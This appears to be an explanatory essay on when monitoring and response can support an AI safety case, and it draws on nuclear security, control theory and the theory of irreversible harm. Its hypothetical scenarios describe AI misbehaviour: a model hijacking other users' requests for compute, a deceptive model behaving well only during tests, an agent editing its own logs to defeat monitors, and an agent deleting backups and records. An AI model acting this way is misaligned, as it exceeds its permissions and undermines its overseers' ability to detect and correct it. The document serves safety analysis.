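# When Monitoring and Response Can Support a Safety Argument, and When Harm Cannot Be Undone

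## What is a monitor-and-respond safety argument?

A monitor-and-respond safety argument is an argument that a system is safe enough to run because someone will detect its failures and deal with them before they do unacceptable harm. Emergency shutdowns in nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts rest on this kind of reasoning, and AI developers now use it too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff who can intervene. The reasoning is sound for many ordinary failures, but it depends on assumptions that people who rely on it often leave unstated about how fast a failure does harm, how easily people can see it and how much of the damage they can repair.

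### Safety cases and the hazards nobody has listed

Engineers usually set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, among them offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. At the same time, regulators moved from prescribing rules and checking compliance to setting goals and requiring operators to argue that their systems met them.

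*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: a claim (which it calls the objective), evidence, an argument and a scope. For an AI agent that handles a company's e-mail, payments and customer records, including some medical files, the claim might be that the agent will not cause more than a stated amount of harm in a year. The evidence includes test results and expert reviews, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claim. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, namely the agent's tools, its permissions and the company where it is used. The developer has the burden of proof, since reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

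Buhl and colleagues also sketch a safety case for a general-purpose model open to the public. Its claim is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument for this claim relies on the model being incapable of serious harm. The system includes a monitor, an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, but the monitor is only described and plays no part in the argument. As models improve, the argument from incapability weakens, and a safety case then has to rely more on safeguards such as monitoring.

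Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without robust evidence that they work, and that they can become a paperwork exercise. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 highlighted this danger. Safety cases are even newer in AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

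The weakness that matters most here is that a safety case can miss hazards. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, and a common way to build a safety case is to list the hazards, give each one a control, and show that the control works. For the customer-records agent, the list might include payments to the wrong account, with a cap on amounts as the control. This approach supports a conclusion about the whole system with evidence about only the listed hazards. A hazard that nobody thought of has no control and no evidence, and a reviewer cannot detect the gap from the document alone, because an incomplete list looks just like a complete one. The test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most serious risks from its models, explicitly has this limit, because it requires safeguards to address "all plausible known vectors" of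 severe harm.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives good reasons to expect gaps in assessments made before release. The tools for assessing models are immature, and the range of possible uses is vast. Some risks arise only when a model meets other systems, or attackers, outside the laboratory. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and some harms take time to develop. The model can also become more dangerous after release. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, without retraining the model. With the higher limit, agent programs that used to stall after a few minutes become usable, and someone uses them against the government of a small country. The company learns of this from journalists.

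"We will notice it and fix it" is an appealing argument because it seems to cover hazards without naming them. In another of their hypothetical cases, a user sets a model the goal of developing a universal antiviral. The model is short of computing power, so it hijacks requests that other customers are sending to other copies of it and replaces them with pieces of its own problem. The company has no specific safeguard against this, but it has a general rule that closes access for all but a few essential users if customers mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. The rule takes effect, the security team concludes by five in the morning that there has been a hack, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. The response works, even though the team finds out only later that the model itself was the hacker.

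In that case, however, the company caught the unnamed hazard only narrowly. In the first hour, about 15% of requests get stray answers and people see only about a tenth of those, so customers can mark at most 1.5% of all responses. If the 3% limit refers to all responses, the rule cannot trigger until an hour later, when the stray share has doubled, and then only if everyone who sees a stray answer marks it.

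### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises, and each must hold for every failure that the operator wants it to cover:

1. The failure produces signs that someone could observe.
2. Someone or something able to act notices the signs.
3. A response exists, and it works.
4. The response takes effect in time.
5. The harm done before then is acceptable.

The first premise does not require the operator to name every hazard, but the operator does have to argue that even a failure nobody imagined would change something that somebody monitors. Sometimes that is much easier. If the customer-records agent paid the wrong person, the payment would appear in the bank ledger whatever the cause, so a daily check of the ledger covers causes that no one has thought of. The ledger would not show, however, that the agent had sent a medical file to a stranger. The best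 signs are warning signs, observable events that precede a worse failure and could prompt action against it, but an operator cannot assume that every failure will have one.

Evidence for the second and third premises has a similar limit. Testers can measure how often a monitor catches the attacks they devise, but they have to extrapolate to estimate how often it would catch other attacks. A good safety case would make that extrapolation explicit and justify it.

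The last two premises need some terms defined. Detection time runs from the start of a failure until word of it reaches a person or system that can act. Response time runs from that moment until the response has taken effect, and harm can build up during both periods. The harm limit is the greatest total harm allowed under the safety argument. The point of no return is the latest moment at which an available response can still keep total harm within that limit. Detection is timely only if it leaves at least as much time as the response needs, so nobody can judge whether it is timely until a harm limit has been set. An hour's delay may be acceptable for an agent that misfiles invoices but far too long for one that is e-mailing patient records.

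Yet these are the two premises that people most often leave unstated. In August 2026, after one of its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described monitoring as something that "detects and allows us to respond to concerning behavior", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. That covers signs, detection and the existence of a response. OpenAI also said the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, but the magazine's account gives no figure for how long the response should take or how much harm could occur in half an hour. The company's guidelines for training runs, published the following month, went further. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI proposed an alert that reaches a person on call and automatically pauses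 the affected run before it leads to harm. That makes timeliness a design goal, but a safety argument would still require evidence that the pause comes soon enough.

Companies probably leave the fifth premise unstated partly because it is awkward to write down, since they would have to say how much harm to other people they are prepared to accept.

### An early version for AI: "Deployment corrections"

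O'Brien and colleagues' report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy sets out a plan for cases in which assessment before release has fallen short. They borrowed its four-stage structure from incident response in cybersecurity. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action and decides who has the authority to act. During monitoring and analysis, staff sort real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the developer restricts the model and moves critical customers to a fallback. Recovery, the final stage, includes a review of why nobody caught the problem earlier.

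The restrictions themselves, which they call deployment corrections, come in five kinds:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing or filtering capabilities;
- prohibiting certain uses;
- shutting the model down.

A developer can combine these, and can make some of them automatic where a human would be too slow.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge difficulties with nearly every premise of the scheme. Too many false alarms teach staff to ignore alerts, and patient attackers can space out their actions so that no one connects them. The response works only while the developer controls access to the model, which rules out models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public or stolen. A developer may also have a response planned but find it too disruptive to use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot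 Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model once thousands of other products run on it.

Harm can also build up faster than people can respond. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. For some acts, any response comes too late. If a model explains how to design a new pathogen, the potential damage is done once a user has the text, so the filter has to act before the output leaves the system. The report distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which repairs the underlying fault. Once a pathogen design has circulated widely, containment has failed. Remediation is still worthwhile because it can prevent the next incident, but it fixes the model and doesn't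 undo the harm already done.

O'Brien and colleagues say that prevention is best and offer corrections as an additional layer of defence, so it would be unfair to read their report as claiming that response makes a dangerous model safe to release. They also warn that competitive pressure could push developers to rely too heavily on corrections.

### OpenAI's "Usage Monitoring" claim

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives monitoring a larger role. Before OpenAI deploys a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, it must show that its safeguards address each known route to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework lists three claims that could show this for malicious users. The first is that users cannot extract dangerous help ("Robustness"), and the second is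 that the people who get access will not misuse it ("Trust-based Access"). The third is that even if the model does help malicious users, monitors can stop or catch them before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm", through automated and human detection and enforcement "within an acceptable time frame" ("Usage Monitoring"). One or more of these claims may be enough for a given route, so a safety argument could in principle rely on monitoring alone.

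This statement of the argument is better than most because it includes the last two premises. But it expresses them only through the adjectives "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and OpenAI does not put a number on the time frame or the scale. If "unacceptable" meant "severe" in the defined sense, an attack that killed several hundred people would fall within the harm limit. OpenAI is unlikely to intend this, since it says that its safeguards address many lesser harms too.

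The evidence that OpenAI suggests for the claim is mostly about its own performance. Testers would measure what share of misuse the monitors catch and what share of their alarms are correct. The company would set targets for how quickly its human teams detect and act on misuse, and compare them with past results. It would also time how long it takes to patch a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals). This evidence is useful and does show how fast the company responds. But if the team acts within a day, a reviewer still needs to know how much harm a malicious user can do in a day. This matters because OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other criteria, its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

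OpenAI makes separate claims about misaligned models, meaning models that themselves act against their developers' intentions. One claim is that oversight "detects and prevents" harm, but not all of the supporting safeguards prevent it. They include human approval of an agent's actions and later review of its logs. For the customer-records agent, human approval would hold a suspicious payment before it was made, while log review would find it the next morning. OpenAI presents its lists of safeguards as illustrations and says many of the techniques need more research. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

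### Three failures of one agent

The same agent can fail in ways that call for quite different safety arguments. Suppose first that it sends a customer a badly worded e-mail. The customer complains, a member of staff apologises, and that settles the matter. Detection can be slow and the response informal, because the company can reasonably accept a few such e-mails a week. The argument depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, and the main thing to check is that the agent cannot send fifty thousand of these e-mails overnight.

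Now suppose that it deletes a customer's record, and a backup exists. This is reversible harm, meaning that what was lost can be restored. The argument now depends on the response, specifically on whether the backup contains the record, whether anyone has tested restoring it, and whether the agent's permissions extend to the backup. It also depends on how soon the deletion is detected. Nobody may miss the record until the customer next calls, and if the company keeps backups for thirty days, a deletion that goes unnoticed for six weeks is permanent.

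If the agent emails a medical file to the wrong person, the company can cut off the agent's access and ask the recipient to delete the file. That may stop further copies, but it cannot make the recipient forget what was in the file. If the harm limit is zero leaked files, the company has to stop the message before it goes out, so a monitor that reads only sent mail cannot satisfy the limit, however quick it is. The company would need another argument, for example that a person approves every outgoing attachment before it is sent.

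If the limit is ten files and staff stop the agent after three, the failure was recoverable because they noticed it while an available response could still keep total harm within the limit. The harm to the three patients is still irreversible, so a company that reports only that it recovered leaves out that harm.

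## When does detecting and responding put a limit on harm?

In the last example, the company could accept ten leaked files, and staff stopped the agent after three. To work out in advance whether to expect staff to stop a failure in time, the company has to compare how long the failure would take to exceed the limit on harm with how long staff would need to notice and stop it.

### Adding up the harm

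Harm can build up throughout the detection time and the response time. Afterwards staff may be able to restore part of what people lost, and some harm may continue even though the response has worked. The total is therefore

$$H = A(D + R) - S + C$$

Here $D$ is the detection time, $R$ is the response time, and $A(t)$ is the harm the failure has done by time $t$. $S$ is the harm that someone later reverses, and $C$ is the harm that continues after the response. The safety argument holds for this failure if $H$ is no greater than the harm limit.

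Suppose the customer-records agent emails one medical file an hour to strangers. Staff find out after five hours and need another hour to cut off its access, so $A$ is six files. $S$ is zero, since the leaks cannot be undone. $C$ depends on what the strangers do with the files. If one of them posts a file online, people may keep reading it long after the agent has stopped.

$S$ is easy to overstate. If the agent pays the wrong person and the bank recovers the money, the company can subtract the payment. If the company compensates a patient for a leaked file, the patient is better off, but the compensation doesn't reduce the number of strangers who have read the file. $S$ also tends to shrink with delay. In the earlier case of the deleted record, the company could reverse the whole loss within thirty days, but none of it after the backup expired.

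How much a delay matters depends on how quickly $A$ grows. The table compares a failure that does one unit of harm an hour with one that starts at that rate and doubles it every hour.

| Detection time plus response time | Total harm at a constant rate | Total harm at a rate that doubles hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 units | about 45 units |
| 10 hours | 10 units | about 1,476 units |

At a constant rate, doubling the delay doubles the harm. If the rate starts at one unit per hour and doubles every hour, the total after $t$ hours is $(2^t - 1)/\ln 2$, so increasing the delay from five hours to ten multiplies the harm by 33. Each further hour adds slightly more than all the earlier hours combined. Harm can grow like this when its cause copies itself, as with a computer worm or an agent that launches more agents. The growth eventually stops because there are no more computers to infect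 or records to leak, but the total by then may be far above the harm limit.

When harm accelerates, an average delay can be very misleading. Suppose one team always takes five hours to detect and stop a failure, while another does it instantly half the time and takes ten hours the other half. Both teams average five hours, and at the constant rate their failures both average five units of harm. At the doubling rate, the first team's failures average about 45 units and the second team's about 738.

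Suppose the harm limit is 100 units, and the response takes three hours to stop all further harm but reverses none of the harm already done. At the constant rate, the total reaches the limit after 100 hours, so staff must learn of the failure by hour 97. At the doubling rate, it reaches the limit after about 6.1 hours, so they must learn of it within about 3.1 hours. By then the failure has done only 11 units of harm and would seem minor to anyone looking at the total so far. At the doubling rate, a seven-hour response would be too late even with instant detection, and a limit ten times as high would allow only another 3.3 hours.

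In general, if the harm would reach the limit at time $T$, staff have to learn of the failure by $T - R$. Whether an alert is fast enough therefore depends on how quickly the harm grows. OpenAI's target of an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity might be enough for a failure that grows over days, but a rate of harm that doubled every five minutes would be 64 times higher by the end of that half hour.

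### Detection that comes too late

Engineers who design security for nuclear sites have made this comparison since at least the 1970s. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, presents a method for estimating whether guards can respond in time to interrupt a thief or saboteur. An analyst lists the steps an intruder must take to reach a target, the time each step takes, and the chance that a sensor along the way detects the intruder.

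The method is based on the principle of timely detection. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a Sandia training course, explains this principle using the critical detection point, the last sensor on the intruder's path where detection still leaves the guards more time than they need to respond. The chance of interrupting the intruder is the chance that this sensor or an earlier one detects them, so later detection doesn't increase it.

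Take an intruder who has to pass three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Chance of detecting the intruder | Time left before the intruder reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 60 minutes |
| Second | 50% | 20 minutes |
| Third | 90% | 5 minutes |

The chance that all three checkpoints miss the intruder is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3.5%, so the chance of detection is 96.5%. But if the guards need 15 minutes to respond, only the first two checkpoints can raise the alarm in time. The chance that both miss is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, so the chance of timely detection is 65%. If the guards need 30 minutes, only the first checkpoint can raise the alarm in time, and the chance falls to 30%.

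Overall detection is 96.5% in both cases, and it would be easy to raise it without making the site any safer. A better sensor at the third checkpoint that detected 99% of intruders would raise overall detection to nearly 99.7% but leave timely detection unchanged. Swapping the first and third checkpoints would keep overall detection at 96.5% but, with a 30-minute response, raise timely detection from 30% to 90%. For the same reason, a developer who reports that monitors catch 96.5% of attacks on an AI system also needs to report how far the attacks had got when they were caught.

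EASI refines this calculation in two ways. The appendix *EASI Model* in Garcia's textbook on physical protection counts an alarm only when detection and communication both succeed, because an alarm is useful only if the guards hear about it. By the same standard, a warning in a log that nobody reads does not yet count as a detection. The method also allows for uncertainty in how long the intruder and the guards will take, so an alarm that seems to leave the guards slightly too little time still has some chance of being useful.

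*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an example in which a saboteur gets past a fence, crosses open ground in view of a camera, and breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. The camera has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, and the sensor at each door has a 97% chance. Each alarm has a 90% chance of reaching the guards, who take four minutes on average to respond. An alarm from the camera leaves them 7.6 minutes. An alarm at the first door leaves 3.6 minutes, which is usually just too little, and one at the second door leaves six seconds.

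The chance of interrupting the saboteur is 35%, even though on these figures the guards would receive an alarm in almost 99% of attempts. If the camera's chance of detection rises to 80%, the chance of interruption rises to 75%. If the camera stays the same but the guards respond in two minutes, the chance of interruption rises to 91%, because an alarm from the first door sensor now gives them enough time. Perfect sensors at both doors would raise it only from 35.2% to 35.4%.

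Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. The Sandia chapter therefore multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then stop the intruder. If detection is timely in 65% of attempts and the guards win 80% of the fights that follow, the site is protected in 52% of attempts. The result is accurate only if both probabilities are accurate and describe the same attack. The course slides describe the shortcut taught in the course for scoring a single path as "now-discredited". According to the slides, practising analysts would fill in the details of the attack and simulate it.

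The chapter also rates the whole site by its weakest path, since an intruder might choose it. That is the right standard for a user trying to misuse an AI system or a model trying to avoid its monitors. It is usually too strict for accidents, such as software faults, because no one is choosing the least guarded path. An operator can therefore reasonably weight each kind of accident by how often it happens, provided that the rare ones do not do far more harm than the others.

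### When one cause defeats several monitors

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.5 is valid only if the checkpoints fail independently, meaning that an intruder who has passed the first is no more likely than anyone else to pass the second. This is often false, because someone with a stolen uniform and a convincing badge has a good chance of getting past both.

Without this assumption, the figures for the separate checkpoints are consistent with timely detection anywhere from 50% to 80% when the response takes 15 minutes. It is 50% if the second checkpoint would catch everyone the first catches, because the first then adds nothing, and it rises to 80% if the two never catch the same person. The 65% from multiplying lies between these, and a tester can find the true figure only by sending the same intruders past both checkpoints rather than testing each alone. In practice, whatever helps an intruder at one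 checkpoint tends to help at the next, so the true figure is more likely to be below 65% than above it.

A shared weakness also limits how much adding monitors can help. Suppose that in one attempt out of ten, the intruder first cuts an alarm line that all three checkpoints use, and that the original figures hold in the other nine. With a 15-minute response, the chance of timely detection drops from 65% to 58.5%. Even if the site added a dozen more sensors to that line, the chance of detection would never exceed 90%.

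In physical security, the standard source of this problem is the insider, who has some combination of knowledge, access and authority and can typically bypass several parts of the protection. The course that taught students to analyse outsiders' paths with software had them analyse insiders by hand, on worksheets. An AI agent with passwords and permissions is closer to an insider than to an outsider. If the agent can edit its own logs, an automated log monitor and a human who reads the same logs are not two independent checks. Two monitors built on the same language model may well miss the same things too.

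One possible remedy is to build the monitors differently from one another, so that they might fail in different ways. Software engineers have tried this with control programs. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) examines the common belief that diversity makes software robust. Sha proposes giving a complex system a simple fallback, and later work on this proposal describes more exactly when a response comes too late.

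### The last moment to act

Sha's Simplex architecture combines a complicated, high-performing controller that nobody can prove is safe with a simple one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complicated one. A decision module monitors the system and switches control to the simple backup when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

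The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define a state as recoverable if the backup could take over from it and keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable region is the set of all such states. Their definition has no time limit because nobody generally knows how long the backup will need to overcome the system's momentum.

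One of their test cases is a water tank. The water rises by one unit per minute while the pump is on (their model doesn't specify the unit of time), and another unit flows in while the pump is shutting down. Suppose for simplicity that the tank overflows above 10 units, that shutting off the pump is the only response, and that a monitor checks the level every half minute. At 9.5 units the tank is not yet overflowing, but it is already too late to prevent it, because the level would reach 10.5 even if the pump were shut off immediately. The recoverable region therefore ends at 9. The monitor also has to allow for the half unit that could flow in before its next check, so it must shut off the pump at any level above 8.5.

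Other engineers build in the same kind of margin. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common technique is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change and the length of a time step. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, has the backup take over when the robot could leave the safe region within twice the interval between checks. A monitor that checks less often therefore has to act earlier, when there is less sign of trouble.

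Acting early can lead to unnecessary interventions. If engineers cannot work out the recoverable region exactly, they have to assume it is smaller than it is, and Yang and colleagues note that the system then switches to its backup when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also finds that any safe rule for switching is limited by how well engineers can characterise the recoverable region. Similarly, an AI developer who sets a cautious threshold for shutting down a model will have false alarms.

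The guarantee also has conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is sure to remain safe only if the backup and the decision module both run correctly. Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) relax that assumption by adding a second monitor and a more robust backup to handle some physical failures. Timing can be overlooked even in this field. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) complain that existing methods for designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe course.

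A system can also look abnormal and still be recoverable. Crespo, Kenny and colleagues studied how to recover aircraft from conditions that may be outside the normal range of flight. They try to map every state from which a given control strategy can safely return the aircraft to level flight, and call this set of states the safely recoverable flight envelope. How alarming a state looks is a poor guide to whether there is still time to act, since a steep dive might be inside this envelope while the tank at 9.5 units is outside its own recoverable region.

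Roboticists have studied when it is too late to respond. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit something whatever it does next. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle moving at 100 kilometres an hour towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle is still undamaged, but it can no longer avoid the wall. The set of such states is much larger at higher speeds. A vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is a hard stop on a dry road, needs about half a metre to stop from 10 kilometres an hour and about 48 metres to stop from 100. At the higher speed, if it can't steer round the wall, it must start braking at least about 1.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit.

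Unseen obstacles make this harder. *Inevitable collision states* applies the idea to a robot that has limited sensors and only partly knows its surroundings. The robot must plan movements that always leave it able to avoid an unexpected obstacle. In practice, it must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance its sensors cover. It gives up speed but does not need a list of the obstacles it might meet. A developer can make a similar trade by limiting how much an agent may do between checks.

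For a safety argument, the recoverable region is a better standard than the inevitable collision state because it counts only the responses an operator actually has. A state is an inevitable collision state only if no possible action could prevent the crash. It is outside the recoverable region if the system's existing backup cannot guarantee safety, even if a better backup could.

The recoverable region also lets us define the point of no return more exactly. At any moment during a failure, the available responses can guarantee some upper bound on further harm, including harm done before they take effect. The point of no return is the last moment at which the harm so far plus the lowest such bound is within the harm limit. This moment can come before any harm has occurred.

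This can happen with the customer-records agent. Suppose that it deletes the company's backups at noon and the customer records at one o'clock, and that cutting off its access takes two hours because a manager has to approve it. Even if a monitor reports the first deletion immediately, the agent keeps its access until two, an hour after the records are gone. To save them, the company would have had to start its response by eleven, before anything was missing. The company needs either an earlier sign, such as the agent's request for permission to delete backups, or an automatic cut-off that doesn't wait for the manager.

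Engineers can calculate the recoverable region of a water tank because they have equations for how water flows. Nobody has such equations for an AI agent with access to e-mail and the internet, whose state includes every password it has copied and every message it has sent. A developer can still set a cautious boundary, for example by treating any unauthorised copying of a password as the last moment to act. But the developer then needs a separate argument, beyond the mathematics of Simplex, that this boundary is early enough.

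### Gradual, observable and reversible

A good rough summary of these conditions is that people can rely on detecting and fixing failures that are gradual, observable and reversible. However, none of these properties is strictly necessary, and having all three is not enough.

Detection and response can limit harm even when a failure is sudden. If the agent deletes all 20,000 customer records in one second, nobody can stop it in time, but the loss is obvious. Staff can restore every record by the afternoon if the company has a complete backup that the agent cannot touch. The remaining harm is what people suffered before then, for example because a clinic had to treat a patient that morning without the medical history. If that kind of harm is within the limit, so is the failure.

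Whether a failure counts as gradual also depends on how fast the response is. A circuit breaker can act in time on a fault that takes a tenth of a second to do serious damage, while a committee that meets every quarter is too slow for a problem that grows over two months.

Detecting and responding to harm usually depends on observability, because someone has to know that something is missing or wrong before it can be restored. Suppose the agent changes one digit in one customer's record each day. The damage builds up slowly, and staff could in principle correct every digit, but they have no reason to look. Once the last correct backups expire, the damage is permanent.

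Scheduled restoration is an exception because it can limit how long some hidden failures last without any monitoring. If the company wipes the agent's workspace every night and rebuilds it from a clean copy, faults in the workspace last at most a day, even if nobody has found them. This works only for things that the company can reset, which excludes e-mails already sent and files that other people have copied. It also requires a copy that doesn't already contain the faults.

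Detecting and responding can limit even irreversible harm when the harm happens slowly. If the agent leaks one medical file a day, and staff notice within a day and cut off its access within another, about two files get out. The company can never recall those files, but two is well within the earlier limit of ten.

The properties can therefore partly make up for one another. Monitoring can limit the harm from a fast failure if everything can be restored afterward, and from an irreversible failure if it unfolds slowly enough for someone to respond. But if a failure does irreversible harm beyond the limit before anyone can respond, or without any sign that someone could notice in time, monitoring cannot keep the harm within the limit, and the operator has to prevent the failure.

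The slogan also leaves out the response, without which a failure with all three properties can still get out of control. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a developer cannot restrict a model whose weights are already public. If such a model does slow, visible and repairable damage, the developer can watch the damage and announce a fix but cannot make anyone install it. A failure may also be gradual only at first. The doubling failure in the first table does less than one and a half units of harm in its first hour, so an operator who judged it by that hour would see little reason to hurry.

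For every failure that could cause harm above the limit, an operator has to show either that someone will detect it in time and the response will work, or that people can fully restore what it damages and any harm in the meantime will stay within the limit. In many real cases, the response stops part of the harm and restoration undoes some of the rest. The operator then has to use the formula to show that the remaining total is within the limit.

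The two routes need different evidence. For the first, the operator needs to know how late in a failure its monitors raise the alarm, how long the response takes under bad conditions, and how often the response works once started. Restoration can usually take longer, but the operator must have tested it on a loss as large as the one it claims to cover. A company that has only recovered single records from its backups does not know whether it could recover all 20,000 in an afternoon.

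## What makes a harm irreversible, and how much should be given up to avoid it?

Restoring something is easy to plan for when someone has kept an exact copy. Most things have no copy, and people call their loss irreversible for different reasons. A polluted lake may recover with enough money and time. A burned painting can't be restored, although insurance can pay its owner. A gambler who has lost everything has no stake left with which to win any of it back. How much to give up to avoid a harm depends partly on which of these it resembles.

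### Senses of "irreversible"

Every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs only one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. Anyone who uses the word to decide what to be careful about therefore needs a narrower definition. But Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of these concepts and found that about three quarters gave no definition.

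Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term, and considers whether each only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. It is easy to slip between describing and evaluating. Calling the mixing of milk into tea irreversible only describes it, but a doctor who calls an injury irreversible usually also means that it is bad.

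For a safety argument, it helps to separate four things that people mean by the word.

Some harms are physically impossible to undo. No one can bring back a dead person, or (so far, at least) an extinct species.

Others are merely too costly or too slow to undo. People can replant a felled forest, so, as Sunstein says, the useful question is often how much reversal would cost, which varies along a continuum. Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the timescale. Buhr and colleagues describe two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that takes 300 years to reverse is irreversible only on the political horizon.

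Money can also compensate for a loss without restoring anything. Sunstein (2018) argues in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that when people call the loss of a wild river irreversible, they often mean that the river was unique and that neither cash nor an artificial watercourse is a substitute. He adds that the river's value is still finite, since people trade unlike goods against each other all the time. But its uniqueness makes compensation hard to judge, and he suggests that in some cases outsiders may never know whether what they did was enough.

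Finally, a harm can destroy the ability to respond. If an earthquake flattens a town's only hospital, the town can rebuild it within a few years, but in the meantime people die of injuries the hospital would have treated. Humanity as a whole could also lose its ability to respond. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes endurable risks, where the victims can recover or find ways to cope, from terminal ones, where they die or are so badly crippled that they can no longer live the sort of life they want. An existential risk is both terminal and global. It threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to curtail its potential drastically and permanently. Bostrom counts even a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

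These senses overlap, and none of them measures how bad a harm is. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but a trivial harm stays trivial even if it is permanent. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet no one thinks wisdom teeth need special protection.

### Irreversible harms that society accepts

Irreversible harm alone should not rule out an action, since that standard would rule out most medicines. Suppose a drug given to a million patients saves 1,000 of them and kills ten. The ten deaths are irreversible, but most people would still want the drug on sale because the 1,000 deaths it prevents would be irreversible too.

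The comparison is this simple only because the number of deaths is bounded. One patient's death from the drug doesn't make another's more likely. Patients start taking the drug at different times, so doctors can notice the early deaths before most of the patients who would eventually take it have done so, and a regulator can then withdraw it. In the terms used earlier, the harm limit is above zero, and the response comes before the total exceeds it.

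*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, a 2014 paper by Taleb, Read and colleagues, treats medicines in much the same way, though it argues for extreme caution elsewhere. They class the harm from drugs such as thalidomide and Vioxx as local, which means that a recall could stop it. They also exempt vaccines from their principle, and antibiotics if the scale of use stays limited. They say a recall would come too late if the harm were systemic.

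The bound depends on both a drug's chemistry and how people use it. If everyone in the world took the same new pill in the same month, and it did its damage ten years later, there would be no early deaths to learn from, and withdrawing the pill would protect no one. A regulator who wanted to rely on recalls would have to insist on a slower rollout.

### What is it worth paying to wait?

Besides acting or refusing to act, a decision-maker can often wait until the likely result is clearer. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the value of waiting. In Sunstein's account, they imagined an authority deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The authority could preserve the forest now and still log it later, but it could not undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher argued that when the authority is unsure of the costs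 and benefits, it should include the value of the lost option in the costs of logging.

An example shows how much can be lost this way. An action has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 120. If the decision-makers wait a year, they will learn which outcome it would have, but the gain would fall to 90 because it would start a year late.

| Choice | Result if the action is good (60%) | Result if it is bad (40%) | Average |
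|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the answer, act only if good | 90 | 0 | 54 |
| Wait, learn nothing, act anyway | 90 | −120 | 6 |
| Act now, and reverse a bad result for a total loss of 5 | 100 | −5 | 58 |

Acting now has a positive average value, so it would pass a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits. Waiting for the answer is worth more than four times as much. The answer is worth 48, the difference in value between waiting with the answer and waiting without it. Economists call this the quasi-option value, the value of what people can learn by waiting, which they lose if they commit irreversibly now.

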